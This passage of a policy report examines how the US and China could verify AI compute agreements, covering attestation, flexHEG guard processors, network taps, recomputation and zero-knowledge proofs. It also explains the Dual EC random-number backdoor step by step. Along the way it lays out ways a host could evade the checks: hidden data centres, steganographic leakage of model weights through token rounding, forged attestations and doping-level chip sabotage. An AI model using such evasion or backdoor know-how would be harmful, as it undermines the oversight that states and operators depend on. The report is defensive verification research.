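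The reply is persuasive about the engineering, but the features are spreading to the wrong places. Nvidia's rule covers cloud companies outside the United States, and the House text of the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad, so neither would require anything of the American data centres that China would want to check. Fleet Intelligence covers only a little over 100,000 chips so far. Its attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H20 and H200. If Congress bans Blackwell sales to China, China will have hardly any lawfully imported chips that the service can attest. Export enforcement might still produce better locks, cheaper tests and perhaps some experience of running attestation across many companies, but it would not leave a working system in the United States or China, the two countries that matter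 most.

### When the chips are Chinese

Huawei and other Chinese companies still can't meet demand. SMIC, China's top chip manufacturer, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to Kok and colleagues. But American restrictions and Chinese policy now both push Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. An AI agreement signed in a few years might have to cover data centres full of chips that no American company designed.

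The United States would then have to believe reports signed with Chinese keys, and its main worry would be forgery. When an American-designed chip runs in China, the United States has power over the designer and also does the checking. It could spy on China or invent a violation, but it has no reason to help China hide one. When the chip is Chinese-designed, China has power over the designer. It could order a copy of the keys and use them to sign logs showing harmless activity for chips that were training a forbidden model. It could also approve firmware that left some runs out of the log, or certify keys on ordinary servers to stand in for chips it had moved to a secret site.

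Each state can forge reports from the chips it designs and uses at home, so China already has reason to distrust reports from American chips in American data centres. Some researchers therefore want to base verification on hardware that both sides can examine or build together.

Washington would also find it harder to count Chinese chips. American auditors can compare Nvidia's sales and shipping records with what a host declares. Chinese manufacturers don't have to show American auditors their records, so inspectors would probably have to count chips at the factories where SMIC makes them.

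## Can verification hardware be built that neither side must take on trust?

A state can forge reports from chips it designs, so its rivals will suspect any verification device it supplies. In arms control, certification assures the host that a device reveals only whether the host is complying, and authentication assures the verifying state that the device's reports are true. Providing both is hard because anyone with enough access to check a device thoroughly also has enough access to tamper with it.

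### Green lights and sealed boxes

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem first. A radiation detector beside a warhead can confirm that it contains plutonium, but a full reading would also reveal much of the warhead's design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which analyse the reading inside a closed box and show the inspector only a green or red light. This protects the host country's secrets, but the host could have built a box that always shows green. The inspector can't take the box home to check, because it may still hold secret data.

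The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, so that the IAEA could check plutonium from dismantled weapons while its shape was still secret. The prototypes tested a few agreed properties, such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. When the initiative ended, the governments had not put the system into use.

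Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector, with a radioactive cobalt source standing in for the warhead. They also designed an information barrier together, so both sides knew what the device should contain, but this didn't prove that any particular device matched the design. The two countries are also NATO allies, with little reason to sabotage each other's equipment.

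In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, two rival states, the United States and the Soviet Union, measured each other's nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it, partly because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable. Each side relied on its own instruments and the host could watch the visitors install them, though a crushed cable is much easier to understand than a computer. The treaty took effect in 1990.

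Three decades of nuclear research have produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal chips, according to Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Some AI researchers want to build one device that both sides can trust. Others would let each side use its own devices and connect them so that each side can check the other's.

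| Proposal | Who designs and makes it | Who installs and inspects it | Suspicion it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG, a guard processor sealed in with the AI chip | An international body agrees an open design, and a monitored factory makes it | Each bloc watches production, and inspectors later check chips at random | The designer has hidden a backdoor in the part that reports |
| Network tap, which fingerprints a data centre's traffic | Each side supplies the processors it relies on | Both sides inspect the cabling and optical parts in the host's data centre | The host is altering the record, or the verifying state is reading the data |
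| Recomputation of sampled work | Each side supplies its own computers | Both sides guard a closed room at the host's site | The host is lying about what a job was |
| Mutually verified data centre | Both sides build it together | Both sides inspect and monitor it, preferably in a neutral country | One side is stealing secrets or rigging the check |

### A guard sealed in with the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could record the chip's work and sign statements about it. The processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into one claim, for example that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without giving the exact figure. If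 someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit, which nobody could trigger remotely, would wipe the signing key and could also destroy the AI chip.

The whole design would be open source, which would answer part of China's objection to Nvidia's chips. But a published design can still contain a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that rivals could review an existing design, create a new one together and justify every choice, or duplicate the critical parts. With duplication, everything would pass through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The enclosures could also be nested. This might raise the cost of the security from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

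Each bloc could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be strong. Aarne and Petrie would not apply this to the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw could let its maker restrict the rival's chips.

Even a flawless guarantee processor could give outsiders power over the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest the processor might block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a quorum of authorised parties approve any rule change, but a state that might be outvoted would still have reason to worry. Enforcement is optional, however, and two rivals could agree to use the processor only for reporting.

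The factory's machines could be locked so that they couldn't make any other design unless an international representative unlocked them. Each bloc would have someone on site. Finished processors would go to testing centres at random, and customers would receive random collections of devices, so nobody could arrange to buy a batch they had secretly altered.

### Taking sixty devices apart

Random selection also helps with the problem that defeated the nuclear inspectors, because the suspicious side can examine some devices before any of them have handled secrets. Suppose a supplier has altered 5 per cent of a large batch, and the other side picks 60 devices at random and takes them apart. The chance that all 60 are sound is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 per cent, so the check finds at least one altered device about 95 per cent of the time.

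| Share of devices altered | Chance that 60 dissections find at least one | Dissections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices. If the supplier had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Dissecting a sample of devices protects the verifying state against large-scale cheating much better than it protects the host against theft. Hiding a huge training run would take many altered devices, which sampling is likely to catch. Stealing a model might take only one. If a batch of 10,000 contains a single altered device, dissecting 60 devices gives a 0.6 per cent chance of finding it.

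The calculation also assumes that examiners would recognise an altered device. Harack and colleagues explain that this is hard with an advanced chip, which has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Examiners would have to photograph each layer under a microscope and then strip it off to reach the next, and it is unclear whether this would work for a whole chip. Nobody knows how to prove that two such chips are identical, so finding no alteration in one is little evidence that another is unaltered.

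Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. According to Cankaya, this adds no components, leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. If examiners missed half of the altered devices they opened, the 95 per cent chance of detection in the table would fall to 78 per cent, and the 45 per cent chance to 26 per cent. If the weakness were in the agreed design, every device would match that design and sampling would not reveal the flaw.

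### No factory is neutral

Somebody also has to make the devices, and no fabrication plant is neutral. TSMC's most important plants are in Taiwan, which China claims, and SMIC's are in China. Harack and colleagues expect the leading manufacturers and their governments to resist letting a rival watch production, because it would expose trade secrets. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to protect a chip from design through manufacture and finds that no single technique is enough. An attacker could plant a flaw in a circuit design that the chipmaker buys from another company, alter the silicon in the factory, or replace it during packaging, and a software update can't repair any of these.

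Supporters of separate monitoring devices reply that these don't have to be advanced, because a device that only computes hashes or reads a sensor does far less than an AI chip. Harack and colleagues point out that examiners can reliably photograph single-layer chips made on much older processes. Rivals could also produce simple chips together in an older plant without exposing the secrets of the newest ones.

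This answer is good for a power meter or a tamper sensor, but less convincing for a device on a fast network cable, where the receiver needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits. Cankaya says securing the supply of such processors takes years and expensive facilities, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust them. Cankaya therefore advises researchers to put much less effort into AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rivals could both trust.

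### Splitting the light

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes how a network tap could work without a processor that both sides trust. The tap would sit where the data centre's network meets the outside world. A processor that the verifying state trusts would hash the traffic in both directions and send that state only the hashes, while the host kept the traffic itself.

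The host would put an optical splitter on the outgoing cable to make sure that only the hashes left. The splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together, would give the host a copy of everything the verifying state receives. The host could then compute the same hashes from its own records and compare them. The verifying state's processor might still send a message through tiny changes in timing or light, so a device controlled by the host would receive the hashes and resend them on its own schedule. A second splitter would let the verifying state confirm that the host's device had not changed them.

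The tap also has to stop the host from smuggling out the results of a secret computation. A host could hide data in fields of internet traffic whose exact values hardly matter, such as the number at which a connection starts counting, so the tap would overwrite these fields with random numbers. Whoever chose those numbers could use them to send messages, so each side's device would first commit to a number, then both would reveal theirs and the tap would combine them. Neither side could steer the result, because each would have fixed its number before seeing the other's.

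A host could hide much more data in AI output. Rounding differences can make a model's answer vary slightly from one run to the next, so a checker has to tolerate small mismatches. The paper estimates that a host could exploit this to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). At full load, 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day. Software that reproduces its output exactly would prevent most of the leakage through AI output, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software with its V4 model in April 2026.

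Even a perfect tap can monitor only the data that passes through it. A host might get data out by radio, through the power lines or even as heat, so both sides would still need to guard and inspect the building. The tap would make the results of a forbidden run hard to take out of the data centre, but it would not stop the run itself. As of April 2026, nobody had built the complete device, although by the paper's estimate a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

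### Running the work again

Hashes alone don't reveal whether a host has broken a rule, so in Cankaya's system the verifying state later picks some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the original data in a closed room at its own site. Each side's computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the job and determine whether the agreement allowed it. If the host had recorded part of a forbidden training run as answers to customers, rerunning the supposed customer queries should not reproduce the recorded traffic. The computers release a verdict only if they agree, and it leaves through a split cable like the one on the tap.

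If the host can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hash, the host fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, the host may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the two sides' computers give different results, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. A device could be rigged to cause such a mismatch, and each one could leak one bit, so the parties would have to agree on how many to tolerate.

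Cankaya thinks this favours the verifying state, because a host that cheats repeatedly must escape detection every time. But the host can practise in secret on a replica, and its rival may dismiss a real fault as an excuse. Iraq obstructed inspectors for reasons other than hiding weapons, and its case shows how dangerous that kind of mistake can be. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating mismatches to others, but without one, a fault as minor as a broken cable could easily cause a dispute.

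Cost could also be a problem. Cankaya wants the equipment to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Critics worry more about speed, since rewriting every program to make its results exactly repeatable could slow honest work and encourage people to move it to unmonitored chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes, however, that many systems for running finished models already repeat their results exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same.

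### A data centre that both sides can wipe

Cankaya would not let the host's data leave the host's own site, even in encrypted form. Harack and colleagues would send it to a jointly built data centre, preferably in a country aligned with neither side. This would give the host less control over its secrets but also less opportunity to tamper with the check. Normally nothing could enter or leave the centre without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device there without the other's consent, in case the other tried to seize the building.

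Some questions may need human judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could examine selected data in the building and send out a single bit for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far away. Unlike a computer's memory, a person's can't be wiped, so in extreme cases the assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations.

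They think construction could begin immediately, but know of no robust public solution to the security problems. No civilian AI data centre is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a capable state. The joint centre would be an unusually attractive target because it would hold both the host's models and the verifying state's secret tests. If nobody can secure it, several of the schemes in their report will not work as described.

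### The first pilots

Engineers have begun to test parts of these systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The firm is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to show that a computer's memory has been wiped.

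Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes in more detail a second pilot, in which the startup is fitting equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each at a government-funded research institute. Lucid wants to check where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they are running. The institute will write the attack plan without showing it to Lucid first, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. The attackers will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, fake power readings and hide data in network traffic.

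Lucid aims to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That would help expose a large lie, but on 50,000 chips a 10 per cent error could hide the work of 5,000. At the rate assumed for the illustrative agreement, those 5,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 580 days.

Neither company's announcement includes test results. Lucid has 18 months for the project and says the project will not produce a "treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale from 16 chips to 100,000, and Lucid thinks the hardest parts are the number of devices and making sure that workers have installed them correctly. Lucid also cites Amodo's review of the field, which rates physical security, tap installation and the security of the recomputation servers as not on track. The review also found that nobody has started attacking recomputation systems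 to find their weaknesses.

Letting an independent institute attack the equipment is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it does not make the equipment acceptable to a rival state. Lucid's check on which model is running also depends on attestation by the H100, and therefore on Nvidia's keys. In an AI equivalent of the 1988 experiment, American and Chinese engineers would have to bring their own devices to each other's data centres and try to fool those devices.

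## Are mathematical proofs neutral between states?

A state will suspect whoever builds the chips, network taps and sealed rooms used to verify a rival's AI. A cryptographic proof, by contrast, is just a file that the host state makes on its own computers. The verifying state can check it on machines it trusts, with software its own engineers have written. No inspector enters a data centre, and the weights and training data stay where they are. Any third country can check the same file, even years later.

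Both China and the United States have expertise in cryptographic proofs for AI. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), who wrote the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, work at Shenzhen University, and researchers at Peking University co-wrote another 2026 paper on such proofs. The American company Anthropic developed the FlashProve system with university cryptographers and published its code. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning rules on how fast AI development may go.

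### From a training record to a proof

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes how a host would commit to a training run. Before training, the host splits the dataset and the initial weights into small pieces and hashes each piece. It then hashes the hashes in pairs until one short value, called the root, is left for the dataset and another for the weights. It publishes a commitment that combines these roots with a hash of the model's design. The host can't change any piece without changing the root, and it can later show that a piece belongs to a dataset of a billion pieces by revealing about 30 hashes. During training, it also publishes roots for the intermediate results of every step.

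The host then proves a statement about the committed data, for example that one training step turned the old weights into the new ones. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck can check a claim about a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds. In each round the verifying state picks a random number, and the host must give an answer that fits both this number and its earlier answers. A host that started with a false total would almost certainly be caught in an inconsistency by the end. In practice the host gets the random numbers by hashing its own earlier answers, so the verifying state doesn't have to be online to question it.

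### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers want three guarantees from a proof system, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines them for AI models. Completeness means that an honest verifier will accept the proof if the statement is true and the host follows the procedure. Soundness means that a host with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes if the statement is false. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

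The definition of zero knowledge relies on a simulator, an imaginary program that has never seen the host's secrets. *VeriLoRA* (2025) explains that if the simulator can produce transcripts that no realistic computer could distinguish from real ones, then the real ones reveal nothing usable about the secrets.

Completeness protects an honest host from a false accusation, and soundness protects the verifying state from forgery. Nuclear engineers spent decades looking for an electronic device that could satisfy both host and inspector, whereas a proof system can come with theorems for both properties. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) puts the soundness error of one system at 2⁻¹⁰³, so a forger would have to compute about 10³¹ hashes for a good chance of success. A hash takes hundreds of operations, but even if it took only one, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would need about 40 years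 at the speed assumed for the illustrative agreement.

A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, but a rival state would worry more about closed models.

### What a state still has to trust

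Soundness holds only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, but a large quantum computer could compute them. Sable and FlashProve rely on hashes, which are probably safer. Secrecy also depends on assumptions. For example, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, assumes that the AES cipher is secure. The United States standardised AES, and some governments might want to replace it with their own cipher.

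Some proof systems also need public parameters generated from a secret, and anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which tested proofs on models of up to 70 billion weights, used test parameters generated on the researchers' own machines. This is fine for an experiment, but rival states could not rely on parameters that one of them had generated.

According to Solberg, a computer has checked the mathematical arguments for FlashProve's three guarantees, but the programs that carry out the protocol have only been through ordinary testing. Small errors can be serious. For example, proof systems calculate with numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, where 7 plus 8 makes 3. Sable's numbers wrap at about two billion, and sums inside a large model can come close to that. Every step needs a check that nothing has wrapped, because without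 it a host could alter the calculation and still pass. A state can write its own program to verify the proofs, but this wouldn't help if the agreed design had left out the check for wrapping.

The exact wording of the statement being proved matters even if everything else works. FlashProve's normal proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token after a given passage. It doesn't check how a service chooses among likely tokens or detect whether the service has cut an answer short. Sable covers whole answers, but only from a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. In one test on ordinary text, this version's most likely token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. A host could prove that the converted version had passed a safety test and then deploy the original, which behaves somewhat differently.

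### A true proof and a hidden data centre

Suppose a host with 50,000 declared chips commits to a record of a training run and proves that the run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit in the illustrative agreement. The proof is sound, and every state that checks it accepts it. Meanwhile, the host trains another model on 30,000 chips at an unreported site and passes 10²⁶ operations after about 97 days. The host never commits to any record of the unreported run, so no statement about its committed data can cover that run, and the proof about the declared run remains valid.

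The verifying state therefore still needs compute accounting, based on a chip count it trusts. After the declared run, the 50,000 declared chips would not have enough time left in a 100-day period for even one forbidden run, but in a 200-day period they would have time for two. A proof helps account for the time on known chips, but the state would need inspectors, satellites or supply records to find hidden ones.

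A host could also do forbidden work that the proof doesn't cover. It could start the declared run from weights already trained at the hidden site, or train the declared model on the answers of a larger, forbidden one. The agreement could deal with the first trick by requiring the run to start from random weights generated from an agreed number. The second is harder to stop, because a proof that the host used a certain dataset doesn't show where the dataset came from.

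Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that, even for declared chips, a trainer that produces all the commitments could invent a consistent record of computations the chips never performed. They therefore want network taps to hash the traffic between the data centre's machines. The host would then have to prove that its committed training run would have produced that traffic. In the stronger version, the auditor owns and installs the taps. The weaker version uses network cards that sign their own reports, and these would be easier to deploy but vulnerable to altered firmware. Both versions still depend on somebody's hardware to show that the proof describes what the machines did.

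### What proofs cost

Checking a proof takes much less computation than making one. An ordinary processor core can check Sable's proofs in 19 to 56 seconds, and zkLLMPoT's take less than half a second to check. The results below for making proofs each come from a single AI chip, but the systems prove different things and use different chips, so the times are only roughly comparable. The figures for zkLLM, a system from 2024, come from Xia and colleagues, who also estimated how much slower VeriLoRA is than ordinary training. FlashProve's overhead figure comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

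| System | What the host proves | Size of model | Proving time | Times slower than the computation itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 13 minutes | not given |
| VeriLoRA (August 2025) | One small fine-tuning step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments | about 1,000 |
| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds, added up from tests of separate parts | not given |
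| FlashProve (November 2026) | The next token after a 1,024-token passage | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 passages | 70 to 95 |
| Sable (November 2026) | A whole sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 |

Proofs about running a finished model have improved quickly. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still rated them as needing research and development, because their overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use at frontier scale. Proving everything a service produces remains unrealistic. At the overheads of Sable and FlashProve, a company that used 10,000 chips to answer customers would need roughly 400,000 to 950,000 more to prove all the answers.

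An arms-control agreement would need far fewer proofs. FlashProve would take about 26 hours on one chip to prove a model's results on a test of 10,000 multiple-choice questions, each 1,024 tokens long. States could therefore soon ask for proof that a very large model had achieved a certain score on such a test. Proofs for tests in which a model works for hours with outside tools are further off, because Sable's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens and a proof about the model would not show that the tools' outputs were genuine.

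Proving a frontier training run isn't practical yet. In VeriLoRA's much simpler case, the proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the training itself. At that ratio, proving a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all the world's frontier AI chips for nearly five months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that the overhead would be about 500,000 times, which would occupy those chips for nearly 200 years.

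Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose avoiding this by having the host prove only randomly chosen parts of the run. As with dissecting a sample of devices, a few hundred random challenges would probably expose a host that had faked 1 per cent of the steps. The estimated overhead for training is 2 to 10 per cent, mostly because the chips would have to produce exactly repeatable results, but this excludes making the proofs. For a model with 405 billion weights, the host would also have to store 81 terabytes of data for the last 100 steps alone.

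These figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Its designers list 13 unsolved problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning after the main run, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the most advanced models depend on at least one of these, so the first working version might not apply to the training runs that governments care about most.

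### Cheaper evidence

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed for a proof by proving less. Their system proves only how well the finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses, not how the model was trained. This could show that a model passed an agreed test, however long its training took, but not that the training had stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

Other methods check the same claim but accept weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with the assumption that a checker can tell different models apart by their internal values. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing to the record takes about 6 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM takes 388 seconds. But the host has to reveal some of those internal values, and a hostile state could look for a model that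 violates the assumption. A company checking its cloud provider might accept these weaknesses, but a state probably shouldn't if its security depends on the result.

Signed logs and recomputation also take much less computing than proofs and can cover ordinary training, but unlike proofs, they require states to trust a chip's keys or a room that both sides guard. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For training runs, recomputation with such access is the realistic choice for the next few years.

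### Who decides what to prove?

Proofs answer part of the sovereignty objection. A host that sends a proof as a file doesn't have to let anyone in or install a foreign-controlled switch, and it can stop whenever it likes. But the two states still have to agree on which statement to prove, and they can't settle that by mathematics.

A limit on computing power is the simplest case, but even here governments have chosen different thresholds. The European Union applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the United States used 10²⁶ until it revoked its order in 2025. At the rate in the illustrative agreement, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold in 29 days. The lower threshold would restrict many more developers, and a state that had already trained larger models might gladly impose it on a rival. Baker and colleagues add that checking compliance with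 a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule reduces the danger.

Safety tests raise a harder problem, because a test result can itself be a secret. In the procedure Liang and colleagues describe, the auditor sets the passing range, the host commits to its model, and only then does the auditor reveal the test. This order stops the host from training the model to pass. But the same procedure can measure how well a model predicts a particular document, and an unusually good prediction suggests that the model was trained on it. An American auditor could submit a stolen Chinese military document and infer from the score whether the model was trained on it. The proof would still be zero-knowledge, since it would reveal only the score.

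The auditor also reveals information, because the host sees the test. Questions about biological weapons might teach the host what the auditor's experts know. The parties would therefore need rules on which questions either side may ask, how many, and whether the host receives exact scores or only a pass or fail. Managed access similarly limits what chemical weapons inspectors may look at.

Whoever wrote those rules would have much of the power that Dong objects to American institutions having now. Even a perfect proof of compliance with an American test would not address that objection.

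## Whose cryptographic standards would the proofs use?

Two states that agreed on a statement to prove would still have to choose the algorithms inside the proof. The host uses a hash to make its commitments and to generate the random challenges, so a flaw in the hash could let it prove something false. It also mixes random numbers into the proof to hide its secrets, and a verifying state that could predict those numbers might uncover them. Governments publish standards for both hashes and random number generators. A rival has good reason to ask who wrote these standards, because an American intelligence agency very probably planted a backdoor in one of them.

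### How the Dual EC backdoor works

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a random-number generator. It stretches a short random secret into a long stream of numbers that should be unpredictable. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. This is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP.

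The generator has two fixed public points, P and Q, and a secret 256-bit state s. To produce output, it computes sQ, takes the x-coordinate of that point, drops the first 16 bits and releases the other 240. The x-coordinate of sP then becomes the next state.

P is always some multiple of Q, so P = eQ for some number e. Finding e from the two points is infeasible, but whoever chose the points could have started from a secret number and calculated e from it. That person can recover the generator's next state from a single output:

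1. Try all 2¹⁶ (65,536) possibilities for the 16 missing bits. The right one gives the full x-coordinate of sQ, and the curve's equation then gives the point itself.
2. Multiply the point by e. The result is e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, and its x-coordinate is the next state.
3. Use each candidate state to predict the next output, and keep the candidate whose prediction comes true.

The same trick works with small numbers if we use powers instead of multiplying points and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose Q is 2 and the secret e is 7. P is then 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 27. If the state is 10, the output is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves 14, and the next state is 27¹⁰, which leaves 6. Someone who sees only the output, 14, but knows the secret, 7, can find the next state by computing 14⁷, which also leaves 6.

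Internet connections expose enough random numbers for this to work in practice. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes tests on several widely used software libraries. The real e is not public, so the researchers replaced the points with ones for which they knew e. Using a small cluster of 16 processors, they broke a connection made with one library in under three seconds. Most of the others took between one and three hours.

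### How it became a standard

In October 2004, John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence a public key for "some random private key". Johnson added that there was another way to generate Q, but the NSA had "kyboshed" it and forbidden public discussion of it. That method would have made it much harder for the designers to know e.

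The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) didn't provide an independent check. Its 2003 draft standard on random numbers did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement containing Dual EC, with the same points P and Q. ISO included Dual EC in its standard in 2005, and NIST followed in June 2006, although researchers had by then shown that the generator's output was not properly random.

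Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described the possible backdoor in August 2007. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. NIST let users generate their own points but advised against it, and products had to use the original points to get government certification. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its software.

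In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The agency has never said that it kept e. Richard George, a former NSA official, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to choose different points. The certification rule and the payment to RSA are hard to reconcile with that account.

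NIST advised against Dual EC within days of the 2013 reports and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014. Outside experts then reviewed how NIST wrote its standards and told it to hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA. NIST has since committed to more open procedures, though American law still requires it to consult the NSA.

### Doubts about honest designs

Dual EC made it harder for the NSA to get its later work accepted. In 2013 the agency published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power, and the US delegation proposed them to ISO the following year. The NSA assured ISO's members that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit the ciphers. Ashur and Luykx (2018), in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, complained that the agency had systematically refused to explain its design choices, and that the explanation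 it finally published left many questions open. Delegates from American allies, including Germany and Japan, were among the doubters.

ISO rejected the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck for its general encryption standards in April 2018, after three and a half years of argument, although nobody had found a backdoor in either. Seven months later it adopted them for the narrower purpose of wireless identification tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The ciphers may well be sound, but the NSA's assurance counted for little because the agency could have given the same assurance about Dual EC.

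A related doubt concerns the constants in NIST's elliptic curves, which come from hashing long seed numbers whose origin nobody has publicly explained. Hashing is meant to stop a designer from picking a convenient constant. But *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) describes how an attacker who knew of a weakness in some curves, unknown to the public, could try seeds until the hash produced a weak curve. If one curve in a million were weak, this would take about a million attempts, which is easy for an intelligence agency. Nobody has found a weakness of this kind in NIST's curves.

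The usual remedy is to derive constants by a public rule, for instance from the digits of π. If NIST had produced Q by hashing a well-known phrase, hardly anyone would have worried about e. But the author of the rule can still choose among many. With 20 famous constants, 10 hashes, 25 ways of writing the number down and 20 starting digits, there are 100,000 natural-looking rules. If one curve in 100,000 were weak, an author who tried every rule would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one that produced a weak curve.

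Two states could remove most of this freedom by first agreeing on the rule for generating the constants and then combining a number from each side. As in the proposed network tap, each state would commit to its number before seeing the other's. This works only for constants whose derivation can be public, not for the parameters that some proof systems must generate from a secret.

### China's own algorithms

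China has its own version of every algorithm that a verification scheme would need, as does Russia.

| Purpose | American standard | Chinese standard | Russian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, for commitments and challenges | SHA-256 | SM3 | Streebog |
| Cipher, for stored or transmitted data | AES | SM4 | Kuznyechik |
| Signature, for logs and attestations | ECDSA | SM2 | GOST R 34.10-2012 |

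A foreign state, like anyone else, could obtain the Chinese algorithms and look for flaws in them. ISO adopted SM2 signatures and SM3 in 2018 and SM4 in 2021, according to the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), a presentation by the Chinese body in charge of these standards. ISO's approval doesn't prove that the algorithms are safe, because ISO also approved Dual EC.

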